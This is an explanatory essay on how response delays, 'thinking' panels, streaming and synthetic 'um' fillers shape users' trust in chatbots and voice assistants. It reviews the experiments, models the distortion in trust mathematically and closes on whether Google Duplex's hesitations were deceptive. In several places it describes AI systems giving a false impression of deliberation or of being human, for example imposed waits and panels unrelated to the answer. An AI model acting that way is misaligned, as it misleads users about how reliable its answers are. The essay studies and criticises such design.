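Deliberation is work that could change the answer. If a chatbot does a sum twice and compares the totals, the second calculation is deliberation even if it gives the same total, because it could have exposed a mistake. Delay is only elapsed time. A display of work is anything that suggests to the user that the machine is working, such as a spinning icon, the words "Analysing your request" or a "hmm".

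The same delay can have different causes. Three chatbots might each take nine seconds to tell a tenant whether a lease allows dogs. The first rereads the lease and finds a clause it had missed. The second takes one second to reach its answer and spends the other eight in a queue at a busy data centre. The third also takes one second, but its designer makes it wait another eight so that it seems careful. Only the first spends the nine seconds deliberating, but the tenant sees the same blank screen each time.

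### Judging work by its apparent effort

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging something's quality by how much effort seems to have gone into it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes a 2004 test in which Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge two paintings by the same artist. They told one group that the first painting had taken 18 hours and the second four, and told another group the reverse. People preferred whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. The heuristic is often sensible, since artists who spend more time on a painting may well paint it better, and most people find hours easier to compare than brushwork. It fails when the extra time didn't improve the work, or when someone made up the number.

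In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) use the term "labor illusion" for the way the mere appearance of work makes people value a service more. In their first experiment, 266 people searched for flights on an imitation travel site, and everyone got the same flights. One group got them at once. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a progress bar alone or a progress bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found.

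People who saw the list valued the service at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only the bar. The list raised ratings at every length of wait, but longer waits tended to lower them. The software stretched the animation to fit the wait, so someone who waited a minute saw the same number of sites searched as someone who waited ten seconds.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its list, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. Without the list, the figures were 42% and 23%. Each group had only about 30 people, so the 62% is weak evidence that a majority would rather wait. There is much stronger evidence that the list made people more likely to choose the slow site (p < 0.01).

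Buell and Norton also varied how much searching the service actually did. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Worth the Wait?* that showing the search affected how much people valued the service, but the amount of searching did not. People responded to the display much more than to the time or the work.

### Waiting without a display

A delay can also make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful when nothing on the screen mentions thinking. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 American adults did three writing tasks with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan for a school collaboration tool, and half did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to quit marketing and become an artist. Each participant was assigned a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds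 between each prompt and the start of the answer. During the wait, the page showed only a pulsing cursor. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

The software requested an answer immediately, stored the text as it arrived, and released it when the time was up, so the longer waits involved no extra deliberation. In the 20-second group, much of the answer would already have been in the server's memory before the participant saw any of it.

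Participants then rated the answers from 1 to 7, with thoughtfulness averaging 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9-second waits and 6.11 after 20-second waits. They also found answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19), but usefulness ratings after 20 seconds didn't differ significantly from either. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the answers, how clear or relevant they found them, or how many prompts they sent.

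The effects are small, and the gain in thoughtfulness is about a third of a point. Tan and colleagues also analysed seven ratings, which increases the risk of a chance finding. Under the strictest common correction for multiple tests, the effect on thoughtfulness would only just remain significant (p = 0.049) and the effect on usefulness would not (p = 0.20).

Did participants think the chatbot was thinking? About 27% of the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, as did 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. These 140 people then described how the delay had affected them, and some gave more than one kind of answer:

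| What participants said about the delay | Number of people |
| --- | --- |
| It had little or no effect | 63 |
| The assistant was thinking or processing | 43 |
| Something might be wrong with the system | 20 |
| The wait was acceptable if the answer was good | 19 |
| They changed how they wrote prompts | 12 |
| It was frustrating or distracting | 10 |
| They used the time to plan or reread | 5 |

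One person who took the delay as a sign of thinking expected a "well planned and well written response". Another, in the 20-second group, wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

The 43 people are 31% of those who answered the question but only 18% of all participants. The question also listed thoughtfulness among the qualities they might have judged differently because of the delay, which could have prompted some to mention it. But a delay can also influence people who don't notice it. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the people who inferred thinking gave higher ratings than the others, so this explanation of the ratings is plausible but unproven.

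### Showing the work

Many chatbots now fill the wait with text about what they are "thinking". Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested such displays on 234 people. Each person told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a panel for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion. One version promised emotional support, and the other promised expert guidance based on evidence. The third group saw no panel.

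GPT-4o wrote the panel text, with instructions to describe the chatbot's values rather than its reply. It wrote the suggestions from one set of instructions for all three groups. The panels therefore looked like work on the suggestions but played no part in producing them. Cox and colleagues had also tried GPT-5, a newer model that can reason before it answers, but rejected it because it took too long.

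The panel that promised expertise raised scores for "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Three of the four items behind this score are about whether the chatbot understood the user, and only one is about trust. The panel that promised support raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6. Neither panel had a significant effect on perceived competence.

Some participants drew the inference that the panel encouraged. One said the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Another, who had seen no panel, complained of "minimal effort". But one participant said the panel had led them to expect a strategic, personalised answer, which made them more disappointed when the advice turned out to be basic.

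Cox and colleagues don't describe a matching five-second wait for the group without a panel, so their results can't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the words. A chatbot that promises expert guidance might seem more trustworthy even if the promise appeared instantly.

Streaming, in which an answer appears piece by piece as the model writes it, also shows the user work in progress. Chen and colleagues found a way to measure its effect on users of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors give two anonymous models the same prompt and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site began storing answers in March 2026. When a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either replayed a stored answer or had the model write a new one. The developers meant the replays to look like normal streaming, but a fault cut the pauses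 short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

Among answers to the same prompt, replaying a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote (one that wasn't a tie) by 25.8 percentage points. 265 stored texts received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. When the text was replayed, visitors were also 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

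Part of the penalty for replays came from the contrast with an answer still appearing beside them. But replays received fewer thumbs-up even when both answers were replays, so the contrast can't explain all of it.

Visitors may have thought that less work went into a replay, or they may have found streamed text easier to follow and skimmed the text that arrived in a block. If ease of reading were the whole explanation, the penalty should almost disappear for one-line answers, such as naming the capital of France. The estimated penalty was smaller for short answers (19 points, against 48 for the longest ones), but the true figure for short answers could be anywhere from about zero to almost 40. Chen and colleagues propose telling half of the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If the penalty is smaller for those readers, the others are probably inferring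 effort from the pace.

### When slowness doesn't help

If people gave credit for time itself, streamed answers should do better when they take longer. Chen and colleagues tested this using slowdowns that happen when a model's provider is busy, which are unrelated to the question. Across about 80,000 votes, doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by an estimated −2 percentage points (margin of error −5.4 to +1.4), so a large benefit from delay is very unlikely.

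Longer waits did make visitors less likely to continue. Visitors asked a second question in 23% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this by about 1.3 percentage points, mostly in the slowest fifth of conversations. Slower replies had the same effect in a separate set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies.

Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 participants in total and found that slowness can count against a machine. In each of the first two, about 300 people imagined having to predict students' academic success or a product's sales, and being able to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Each participant judged six predictions, three that came quickly ("immediately", for example) and three that came slowly ("after a long pause"). People thought the colleague's slow predictions were more accurate than the fast ones, but thought the algorithm's slow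 predictions were less accurate. These effects were all small, with standardised sizes of 0.25 and 0.15 for the colleague and 0.11 and 0.14 for the algorithm.

In both cases, people assumed a slower prediction had taken more effort, but they considered prediction hard for a person and easy for an algorithm. A colleague who takes time over a hard task seems conscientious, but extra time on an easy task adds nothing and may suggest something has gone wrong. In another of the studies, which offered people money for good decisions about sports predictions, they relied more on an algorithm's quick predictions than on its slow ones.

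Participants in the first two studies only read about the waits, and a written description of a "long pause" may suggest a crash more readily than a nine-second wait in front of a chatbot does. The word "algorithm" in 2020 also probably made people think of a statistical formula. People who expect a chatbot to reason through a problem may be more willing to see a delay as useful.

### Do the results conflict?

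The experiments varied different things, as the table shows.

| Source | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buell and Norton | A list of work in progress; length of the wait | The search results | The list raised perceived value; longer waits tended to lower it |
| Tan and colleagues | Time before the first word | The model and the streaming speed | Answers seemed more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2 |
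| Cox and colleagues | A panel describing the chatbot's aims | The instructions for writing the suggestion | More perceived understanding or empathy, but no clear gain in competence |
| Efendić and colleagues | The described speed of a prediction | The description of the algorithm or colleague | Slow algorithms seemed less accurate, slow colleagues more accurate |
| Chen and colleagues, replays | Whether text unfolded or appeared at once | The text | Text that appeared at once lost far more often |
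| Chen and colleagues, congestion | Total time to write an answer | The model; length, by statistical adjustment | No detectable gain from slowness |

Tan and colleagues found a benefit from delay and Chen and colleagues found none from congestion, but these results are compatible. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, and the benefit had levelled off by nine seconds. The typical answer on compar:IA took 20 seconds to finish, so most visitors may already have been waiting too long for further delay to improve their opinion of it. compar:IA also holds back both answers until both models have started. If a slow start makes an answer seem thoughtful, it would do so for both answers, and votes between them wouldn't show the effect.

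A more serious conflict is that Tan and colleagues found that slowness helped a machine, while Efendić and colleagues found that it hurt one. The tasks differed, and people may think that good advice takes a machine more effort than a sales forecast does. Participants also had different opportunities to compare speeds. Each of Tan and colleagues' participants experienced one delay throughout, while participants in the first two prediction studies saw the same algorithm respond both quickly and slowly. Efendić and colleagues report that slowness affected judgments of algorithms less consistently when people saw only one speed, and that slow predictions seemed worse as people gained experience with the algorithm.

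The studies also asked different questions. Tan and colleagues found that delay affected ratings of thoughtfulness, whereas Efendić and colleagues asked about accuracy. A user could reasonably think that a slow answer reflects more nuances but is no more likely to be correct. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the rating closest to accuracy was trust in the information, and delay had no detectable effect on it. Nobody has yet varied the task, the delay and the chance to compare speeds in a single experiment, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

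### From text to speech

The largest of these effects has no direct counterpart in speech. A written answer can fill the screen in a third of a second, but a spoken answer always comes out gradually. If people think better of answers that arrive gradually, a voice assistant benefits even when it doesn't hesitate.

The timescale also differs between text chat and spoken conversation. A text chatbot that began its answers after two seconds seemed less thoughtful than one that took nine. In spoken conversation, people usually reply within a fraction of a second, so two seconds is already a long gap.

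Maslych, Katebi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, studied delay in spoken conversation. Fifty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets talked to nine characters, including a hotel receptionist, a shop manager and a museum volunteer. The software took about 1.5 seconds to recognise the participant's speech, generate a reply with a language model and synthesise the voice. For some characters, it delayed the reply to 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. While participants waited, the character either did nothing, displayed a loading icon and played a processing sound, or struck a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". Each participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and filler.

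Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and less engaging, and left a worse impression. When the character did nothing during the wait, its competence ratings were significantly lower at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5 seconds. The spoken fillers made the two longer waits seem shorter, but they didn't significantly improve competence ratings at any particular delay. An overall comparison of the three filler types found a small difference in competence, so a modest benefit is possible. Of the 54 participants, 35 ranked the spoken fillers and poses first for future systems.

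Delay may have hurt these characters because their tasks took little thought. A good receptionist doesn't need six seconds to think about checking in a guest, so the obvious explanation for the pause is that something is wrong. This would fit the findings about algorithms and easy tasks. But Maslych and colleagues did not ask how thoughtful the characters seemed. They also measured competence by asking whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", so a slow character could have scored lower just for being less interactive.

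Some participants took the performance for thought. One said the gestures "made me subconsciously realize they were thinking". Another found it cartoonish that a character went into a thinking pose after everything the participant said. In the longer waits, the character was usually still posing after its reply was ready.

The wording of a filler may affect whether people hear doubt or thought in it. Maslych and colleagues review research in which simple fillers made a robot seem less intelligent, while longer ones, such as "let me think" with a scratch of the chin, covered a delay without this effect. One explanation is that "uh" leaves the listener to guess what is wrong, while "let me think" gives an acceptable reason for the delay, though a system can say either when it has nothing left to compute.

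The evidence that people hear doubt in a bare "um" is much stronger than the evidence that they hear deliberation. Silence hasn't been shown to make spoken answers more believable either, since Lavnikevich found no detectable change in belief after a six-second wait. A test of whether an "um" changes belief in spoken answers could include both easy and hard questions and also ask listeners how thoughtful each answer seemed.

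### Waits that do improve an answer

People who take a delay for thought are sometimes right. Reasoning models do extra computation before they reply, typically by writing out intermediate steps. A system may also search the web or a set of documents. This work is deliberation because it can change the answer, and it takes time. When GPT-Live passes a difficult question to its backend model, the system may well be doing useful work during the pause that follows.

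The length of the wait is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The same computation takes longer on a busy server, and a model may spend the most time on the questions it is most likely to get wrong. In a hypothetical example, a reasoning model takes five seconds on easy questions and gets 95% of them right. It takes 30 seconds on hard ones and gets 70% right, compared with 50% without the extra time. The extra time helps, but the slow answers are still wrong six times as often as the fast ones. A user who trusts the slow answers more is wrongly assuming that, because time improves an answer, slow answers are more accurate than fast ones.

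Users can't easily tell useful computation from an imposed wait. They can time the delay, but the total doesn't show how much of it went into the answer. They might recognize a fixed delay as artificial if the system took nine seconds to add two and two, but a designer could easily make the delay longer for harder questions. Users can't rely on the display either. Cox and colleagues point out that the "thinking" it shows may have nothing to do with how the system produces its answer, and Buell and Norton's animation listed searches that weren't taking place.

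A record of when the model finished its answer and when the software released it would show whether the software had held the answer back, but companies rarely give users one. The site compar:IA is unusual because it publishes its source code, response times and a label for each stored answer, which let Chen and colleagues identify the replays. Visitors had none of this information when they voted.

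## How an uninformative hesitation distorts trust

Someone who can't tell why a machine paused may interpret the pause as they would a person's. If the machine's pauses are unrelated to whether its answers are right, this habit leads the listener to trust some answers too little and others too much. Simple arithmetic shows how large these errors could be and why they are easy to miss.

### A human rule applied to a machine

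In a hypothetical example, a person answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, saying "um" before 20% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. An "um" therefore precedes 160 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so a listener who hears one should be about 62% sure that the answer is right (160 out of 260). Of the other 740 answers, 640 are right, so a listener who hears no "um" should be about 86% sure.

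Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(right | "um") = P("um" | right) × P(right) ÷ P("um") = 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.62

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that an answer is right given that it began with "um". The listener starts at 80%, the speaker's overall accuracy, and lowers that estimate because the speaker says "um" more often before wrong answers.

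Suppose a voice assistant is also right 80% of the time and says "um" before 26% of its answers, but is as likely to say it before a right answer as before a wrong one. The formula becomes 0.26 × 0.80 ÷ 0.26, which is 0.80. The listener should be 80% sure of every answer, with or without an "um". The table shows what happens if the listener interprets the assistant's "um" as they would the person's.

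| Speaker and delivery | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right | Listener's belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, "um" | 160 | 100 | 62% | 62% |
| Person, no "um" | 640 | 100 | 86% | 86% |
| Assistant, "um" | 208 | 52 | 80% | 62% |
| Assistant, no "um" | 592 | 148 | 80% | 86% |

The listener trusts the assistant's hesitant answers about 18 points too little and its fluent ones about 6 points too much. The second error is smaller, but it affects the 148 of the assistant's 200 wrong answers that come without an "um". The listener is 86% sure that each of these is correct.

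### Why average trust can look right

If asked how often the assistant is right, this listener would say about 80%, which is correct. The large error on a quarter of the answers cancels the smaller, opposite error on the rest (0.26 × 62% + 0.74 × 86% ≈ 80%). A researcher who compared average trust with average accuracy would conclude that the listener trusts the assistant the right amount. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to ask about hesitant and fluent answers separately.

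The errors cancel because the assistant hesitates exactly as often as the person does. An assistant that never said "um" would also mislead this listener, who would be 86% sure of everything it said. Fluency is evidence of accuracy in the person but not in the assistant. A survey would detect this error, though, because average trust would be 6 points too high.

### What the mistake costs

The Brier score is a standard way to grade beliefs stated as probabilities. Here, the belief is the listener's probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer is right. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), averaged over all the answers. Lower scores are better, and a listener who was always 50% sure would score 0.25.

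A listener who ignores the assistant's "ums" is 80% sure every time. Each right answer adds 0.2², or 0.04, and each wrong one adds 0.8², or 0.64. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.160.

For a listener who follows the "ums", it is easier to use a general formula. If a share *p* of some answers are right and the listener's belief about each of them is *b*, then

average Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)²

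The listener can't reduce the *p*(1 − *p*) part without better information about which answers are wrong. The (*b* − *p*)² part is a penalty for having the wrong belief. This penalty is about 0.034 for the assistant's hesitant answers and about 0.004 for its fluent ones. Weighted by how common each kind is, the penalties add 0.012, which brings the listener's score to 0.172.

With the human speaker, the same rule scores 0.148, which is 0.012 better than ignoring the "ums". This gain equals the loss with the assistant, so someone who got half of their answers from each and used one rule for both would do no better overall than if they ignored hesitation.

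The next table varies how often the assistant hesitates.

| Answers with "um" | Listener's average belief | Actual accuracy | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 86% | 80% | 0.164 |
| 26% | 80% | 80% | 0.172 |
| 50% | 74% | 80% | 0.179 |

In the middle row, the listener's average trust matches the assistant's accuracy, but their beliefs about individual answers are worse than with an assistant that never hesitates. A company that added occasional "ums" to a fluent voice could bring average trust closer to accuracy while making its users worse at judging each answer.

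These losses would be smaller if people's hesitation were a weaker cue. With the illustrative rates used earlier for the Tilburg quiz (fillers before 22% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones), the loss from relying on the assistant's hesitation would be about 0.004 instead of 0.012.

The harm a wrong belief does also depends on how sure the listener needs to be before acting on an answer without checking it. Suppose someone asking about medicine doses needs to be at least 85% sure. With the correct belief of 80%, they would check all 1,000 answers. With the human rule, they check the 260 hesitant ones and act on the other 740, of which 148 are wrong. If the stakes were lower and 70% were enough, they should act on every answer, but the human rule would have them check the 260 hesitant ones, which are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. If 60% were enough, the "ums" would not affect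 what they do, because their belief never falls below 60%.

### When a pause counts in the answer's favour

Other listeners may take a pause as a sign of careful thought, as some users of slow chatbots did. Such a listener might be 90% sure of an answer that follows an "um" and 76% sure of one that doesn't. Average trust is again about 80%, and the Brier score is 0.164. The listener now places too much trust in the 52 wrong answers with an "um" and too little in the 592 fluent right answers.

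If some listeners hear an "um" as doubt and others hear it as thought, their errors can offset each other in the average. With equal numbers of each, the average belief is 76% after an "um" and 81% without one. This 5-point drop is the average of a 24-point drop among listeners who hear doubt and a 14-point rise among those who hear thought. If slightly more than a third of the listeners heard doubt and the rest heard thought, the average difference would vanish. An average effect close to zero, such as Lavnikevich found when a voice assistant waited six seconds before answering, therefore doesn't prove that individual listeners ignored the delay.

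The same person could also react in both ways, hearing doubt when the assistant pauses before giving a date and care when it pauses before giving advice. Experimenters measuring how far hesitation misleads people should look at each listener's beliefs and at different kinds of question, because an overall average could hide both patterns.

### Discounting an "um" because of who says it

People can stop treating a speaker's hesitation as a sign of uncertainty or deliberation, for instance when they know something about the speaker that makes the hesitation uninformative.

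*Does experience change the informativity of disfluency* (Langlois, 2019) describes in detail experiments that Arnold, Hudson Kam and Tanenhaus reported in 2007. People saw familiar objects, such as an ice cream, and abstract symbols with no obvious name. They heard the start of an instruction, such as "Click on the red" or "Click on thee uh red", and guessed which of two red items the speaker meant. After "thee uh", they were more likely to choose the symbol, presumably because it is harder to name. This preference disappeared when the experimenters told people that the speaker had object agnosia, a condition that makes it hard to recognise even ordinary objects. Such a speaker might say "uh" before either item.

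Listeners may find it harder to take into account a cause of hesitation that comes and goes. *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency* summarises another of these experiments, in which loud noises or beeps sometimes gave the speaker an obvious reason to stumble. Listeners said afterwards that the noise must have been distracting, but they still expected the speaker to mention something hard to describe. Barr and Seyfeddinipur suggest that listeners may have had too little time to connect the noise with the disfluency, since the two came within a second of each other. They also suggest that the "uh" may have pointed to some other difficulty, because speakers don't need to say "uh" to account for a noise that everyone can hear.

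If the same holds for voice assistants, telling users once that a voice says "um" for style might work better than showing a "slow connection" icon during each delay. But the experiments involved guesses about pictures, and people might weigh such information differently when deciding whether to believe an answer.

Barr and Seyfeddinipur found that listeners could adjust from one trial to the next when the relevant fact was who was speaking. Their 92 participants looked at pairs of abstract images and moved a mouse towards the one a recorded speaker was describing. Before each test, they heard four descriptions, so that one image in the next pair was familiar and the other new. A woman then described the new image, starting either with an "um" or with a cough or sniffle. In some trials she had also given the earlier descriptions, and in others a man had given them, so both images were new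 to her.

When the woman had given the earlier descriptions, participants moved the mouse about 10% further towards the new image after an "um" than after a cough or sniffle, before she began to describe it. The "um" had no significant effect when the man had given the earlier descriptions. Participants had apparently considered what would be hard for the woman to describe, not just what was new to themselves. Yoon, Jin and colleagues (2021) report in *What's New to You* that four-year-olds also interpret a disfluency according to what the speaker knows.

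To interpret a machine's hesitation, a listener needs some idea of what is hard for the machine, and assumptions based on people can be wrong. A language model may produce an obscure date as quickly as a famous one. A listener who imagines the model searching its memory will have a plausible but mistaken explanation for an "um" that a designer added for style.

Listeners can also discount hesitation because of the group a speaker belongs to. In *Native 'um's elicit prediction of low-frequency referents, but non-native 'um's do not*, Bosker, Quené and colleagues (2014) tracked the eyes of Dutch listeners who were told to click on one of two pictures, one with a common name, such as "hand", and one with a rarer name, such as "sewing machine". In one experiment, when a native speaker said "uh", the 35 listeners looked more at the rarer object before hearing its name. In the other, 36 listeners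 heard a Romanian woman who knew little Dutch, and her "uh" had no such effect. She had copied the native speaker's recordings sentence by sentence, so the two sets of instructions were similar apart from her strong accent. Her "uh" probably had no effect because people know that a beginner can struggle with common words as well as rare ones.

It is unclear whether people see an assistant as more like the native speaker or the beginner. They heard doubt when a robot said "uh", so they don't discount every machine's hesitation, but experienced users of voice assistants may interpret the sound differently.

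### Learning what a speaker's "uh" predicts

Listeners who start with the wrong rule might still correct it with experience. Bosker, van Os and colleagues tested this in *Counting ‘uhm’s* (2019), using the same kind of pictures and 120 instructions per person. One group of 15 listeners heard a native Dutch speaker say "uh" only before rare words, while another 15 heard her say it only before common words, the reverse of what people usually do.

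Both groups began with a slight tendency to look at the rarer object after "uh". This tendency grew in the group that heard "uh" before the names of rarer objects. In the other group it reversed, and listeners came to expect a common word after "uh". None of them reported noticing the pattern, so they seem to have learned it without trying. A second experiment, with 37 listeners and no repeated pictures, produced much the same result.

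With the Romanian speaker, listeners learned the usual pattern but not the reversed one, although her "uh" predicted the next word just as reliably in both. Bosker and colleagues (2019) suggest that after hearing her hesitate over words like "hand", listeners decided that she found all Dutch words difficult and stopped treating the "uh" as a clue. People who discount an assistant's "ums" in the same way may fail to notice if an update makes them meaningful.

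Other evidence that people learn such patterns is mixed. In the first of two experiments by Langlois, with 48 listeners, one speaker said about four in five "uhs" before objects that had just come up, where people seldom have trouble. Listeners still expected a new object after an "uh", just as they did with a speaker who hesitated in the usual places. In the second, a speaker hesitated twice as often as usual but in normal places, and this didn't weaken the effect either. So hearing a lot of "uhs" may not be enough to make people ignore them.

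Langlois had only about 24 listeners for each speaker, and the unusual pattern had exceptions, whereas the "uh" in the 2019 experiments predicted the next word every time. Either difference could explain why Langlois's listeners didn't adjust. *Information status relates to production, distribution, and comprehension*, a paper on how speakers mark new information, reports that listeners appear to use fine-grained calculations of such patterns only in some cases.

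A decorative "um" predicts nothing, and listeners may find that harder to learn than if it predicted the opposite of what they expected. Bosker and colleagues (2019) propose that people learn from failed predictions. A listener who expects a rare word after "uh" but always hears a common one is wrong every time. If "uh" comes before rare and common words equally often, the same listener is right half the time and has less reason to change that expectation.

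In most earlier experiments on what listeners expect after a disfluency, "uh" came equally often before easy and hard items. Researchers rarely reported that listeners' expectations faded during the session, but Bosker and colleagues (2019) note that they rarely looked for this. They describe an exception in which five-year-olds heard two speakers who each had a favourite colour. The children expected a disfluent speaker to name an object in a colour that this speaker liked less. The expectation weakened slightly over the session, and weakened faster when the experimenters added more instructions that contradicted it.

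*Partner-Specific Adaptation in Disfluency Processing* (Yoon and Brown-Schmidt, 2024) is the most relevant test of an uninformative "um". In one condition, the speaker was disfluent before unfamiliar objects and fluent before familiar ones. In the other, disfluency was uninformative because fluent and disfluent instructions could refer to either kind of object. Listeners used disfluency less to predict the next object in the second condition, whether they heard one speaker or several. This is consistent with people learning to discount an uninformative cue, but it could also happen if listeners came to rely more on the informative cue and no less on the uninformative one.

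### Why users seldom get the feedback they need

The laboratory tasks made learning easy because the listener heard the same voice repeatedly and found out within about a second of each "uh" whether the next word was the expected one.

A user can learn that an assistant's "ums" are unrelated to its accuracy only by finding out whether its answers were right. This is often slow, because people usually ask questions they can't answer themselves. Someone who hears a wrong date for the opening of the Suez Canal may never discover the mistake, or may discover it weeks later, after forgetting whether the assistant hesitated. Feedback is quicker for some questions, such as whether a shop is open, but it tells the user little about the answers they never test.

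Even with perfect feedback, a user would need many answers to learn that an assistant's hesitation is random. In the worked example, an ideal reasoner might start out undecided about whether the assistant hesitates as the person does or at random. This reasoner would need to check about 90 answers, on average, before the evidence favoured random hesitation by 20 to 1. A user who reasoned just as well but checked only one answer in 20 would need to ask about 1,800 questions. The assistant's voice model might also change in the meantime, as ChatGPT's did in 2026.

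The effect of checking answers also depends on which ones a user checks. Someone who follows the human rule is most likely to check the hesitant ones. They would find that 80% of these are right, not 62%, and might learn to trust them more. But they would learn nothing new about the fluent answers and could remain 86% sure of them. Their average trust would then rise from 80% to about 85%, because checking would have corrected their excessive doubt about the hesitant answers but not their excessive trust in the fluent ones. A user who checked a few answers at random would be more likely to notice both errors.

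### Could people's own hesitation lose its meaning?

If listeners learn that a machine's "um" doesn't indicate uncertainty or deliberation, they might start to discount the sound when people make it. This is a conjecture, since none of the experiments described here tested whether hearing a synthetic voice changes how people interpret a human one.

Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the answers come from the person and half from the assistant, and the listener can't tell which is which. The listener's best estimate is that an answer has about a 71% chance of being right after an "um" and an 83% chance without one. They will then be too cautious about the assistant's hesitant answers and not cautious enough about the person's. The person's "um" is still as informative as before, but the listener makes less use of it.

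People who ignore an assistant's "ums" might still notice a friend's when they know who is speaking. The listeners in Barr and Seyfeddinipur's experiment kept track of what each speaker had already described, and those in Yoon and Brown-Schmidt's experiments adapted to how particular speakers used disfluency. The risk of ignoring a person's hesitation seems greater when the speaker's identity is unclear, for instance on a phone call from an unfamiliar number that might come from a person or a voice agent.

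Much would also depend on what people learn. If they conclude only that this assistant says "um" for no reason, they would interpret human hesitation as before, but if they conclude that people do it for no reason too, they would discount human hesitation as well. A child who talks to an assistant every day might be more likely to draw the broader conclusion than an adult with decades of experience with human speech, though this too is a guess.

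### Measuring the distortion directly

The experiments above mostly recorded where people looked or moved a mouse. The test of belief proposed earlier, in which a current synthetic voice answers hard questions with and without an "um", could measure misplaced trust with a few changes.

The experimenter would tell participants that 80% of the answers are right, and would add an "um" to 26% of the answers at random. After each answer, participants would say how likely it is to be right, as a probability, instead of just saying whether they believe it.

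The experimenter could pay participants more for lower Brier scores. The penalty (*b* − *p*)² is smallest when the stated belief equals the probability that the answer is right, so participants would do best by reporting what they really think.

Because the experimenter adds the "ums" at random, a listener who consistently believed hesitant answers more or less than fluent ones would be making a mistake. Someone who followed the human rule from the worked example would show a difference of about 24 points in average belief, and someone who ignored the "ums" would show none. Someone who took them for careful thought would show a difference in the opposite direction. Opposite differences could cancel out in the average, so the analysis should report how individuals differ as well as the average.

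To study learning, the experimenter could tell half the participants after each answer whether it was right, and see whether the difference shrinks over a few hundred answers. In another group, the "ums" would come before 20% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, as in the hypothetical person's speech. If people respond to the informative and the random "ums" the same way even after feedback, they are relying on the sound itself and not on how well it has predicted wrong answers.

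A final stage could test the conjecture about human speech. Participants would first spend a long session listening to either the randomly hesitating voice or a synthetic voice that never hesitates, with both sessions the same length. They would all then listen to recordings of a real person whose "ums" do predict errors. If people who had heard the random "ums" made less use of the real person's, the randomly hesitating voice would have made them worse at judging human speakers.

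## Whether synthetic hesitation is deceptive

A stopped clock misleads people who glance at it, but we wouldn't normally say that its owner has deceived them. We might if the owner had stopped it on purpose, or had left it in a shop window knowing that passers-by relied on it. Similarly, an assistant's "um" can give listeners a false belief without anyone having deceived them. The case for calling it deceptive has four steps:

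1. The hesitation leads listeners to believe that the system is unsure or is thinking.
2. That belief is false.
3. The designer intends listeners to have the belief, or benefits from it and could prevent it.
4. Producing a false belief in this way is deceptive.

Anyone who accepts all four steps has to accept that the hesitation is deceptive, but not that it is wrong, since most people tolerate some deception, such as white lies. The argument fits decorative hesitation best, but even there each step is open to dispute. Google's Duplex is a useful test case because its engineers published their reasons for making it say "um".

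### Google Duplex

Google announced Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make bookings for its users, on 8 May 2018. At the company's developer conference, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. According to Quartz, the voice said "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd" and asked for a time "between 10am and, uh, 12pm". The people who answered apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine.

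*Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) gives several reasons for the software's hesitations. The software made some of its speech by joining recorded sounds, and it added a "hmm" or "uh" when those sounds differed widely. It also added them during what the engineers called synthetic waits, to signal that it was still processing. In Google's user studies, conversations with these hesitations seemed more familiar and natural.

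Speed was another reason for the hesitation. People expect an instant reply to a simple "hello?", so in such cases Duplex used faster, less reliable models. In extreme cases it used a rough approximation and usually replied more hesitantly, as a person might if they hadn't quite understood. The engineers also sometimes added a delay, because an immediate reply to a complicated sentence sounded unnatural.

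Duplex therefore mixed several kinds of hesitation. An "uh" at the join between two recordings did not indicate uncertainty. The hesitant replies that accompanied rough approximations were more informative, because Duplex was then more likely to have misunderstood. A receptionist who heard doubt in one of those replies would have had some reason to repeat herself, but she couldn't have told which kind of hesitation she was hearing.

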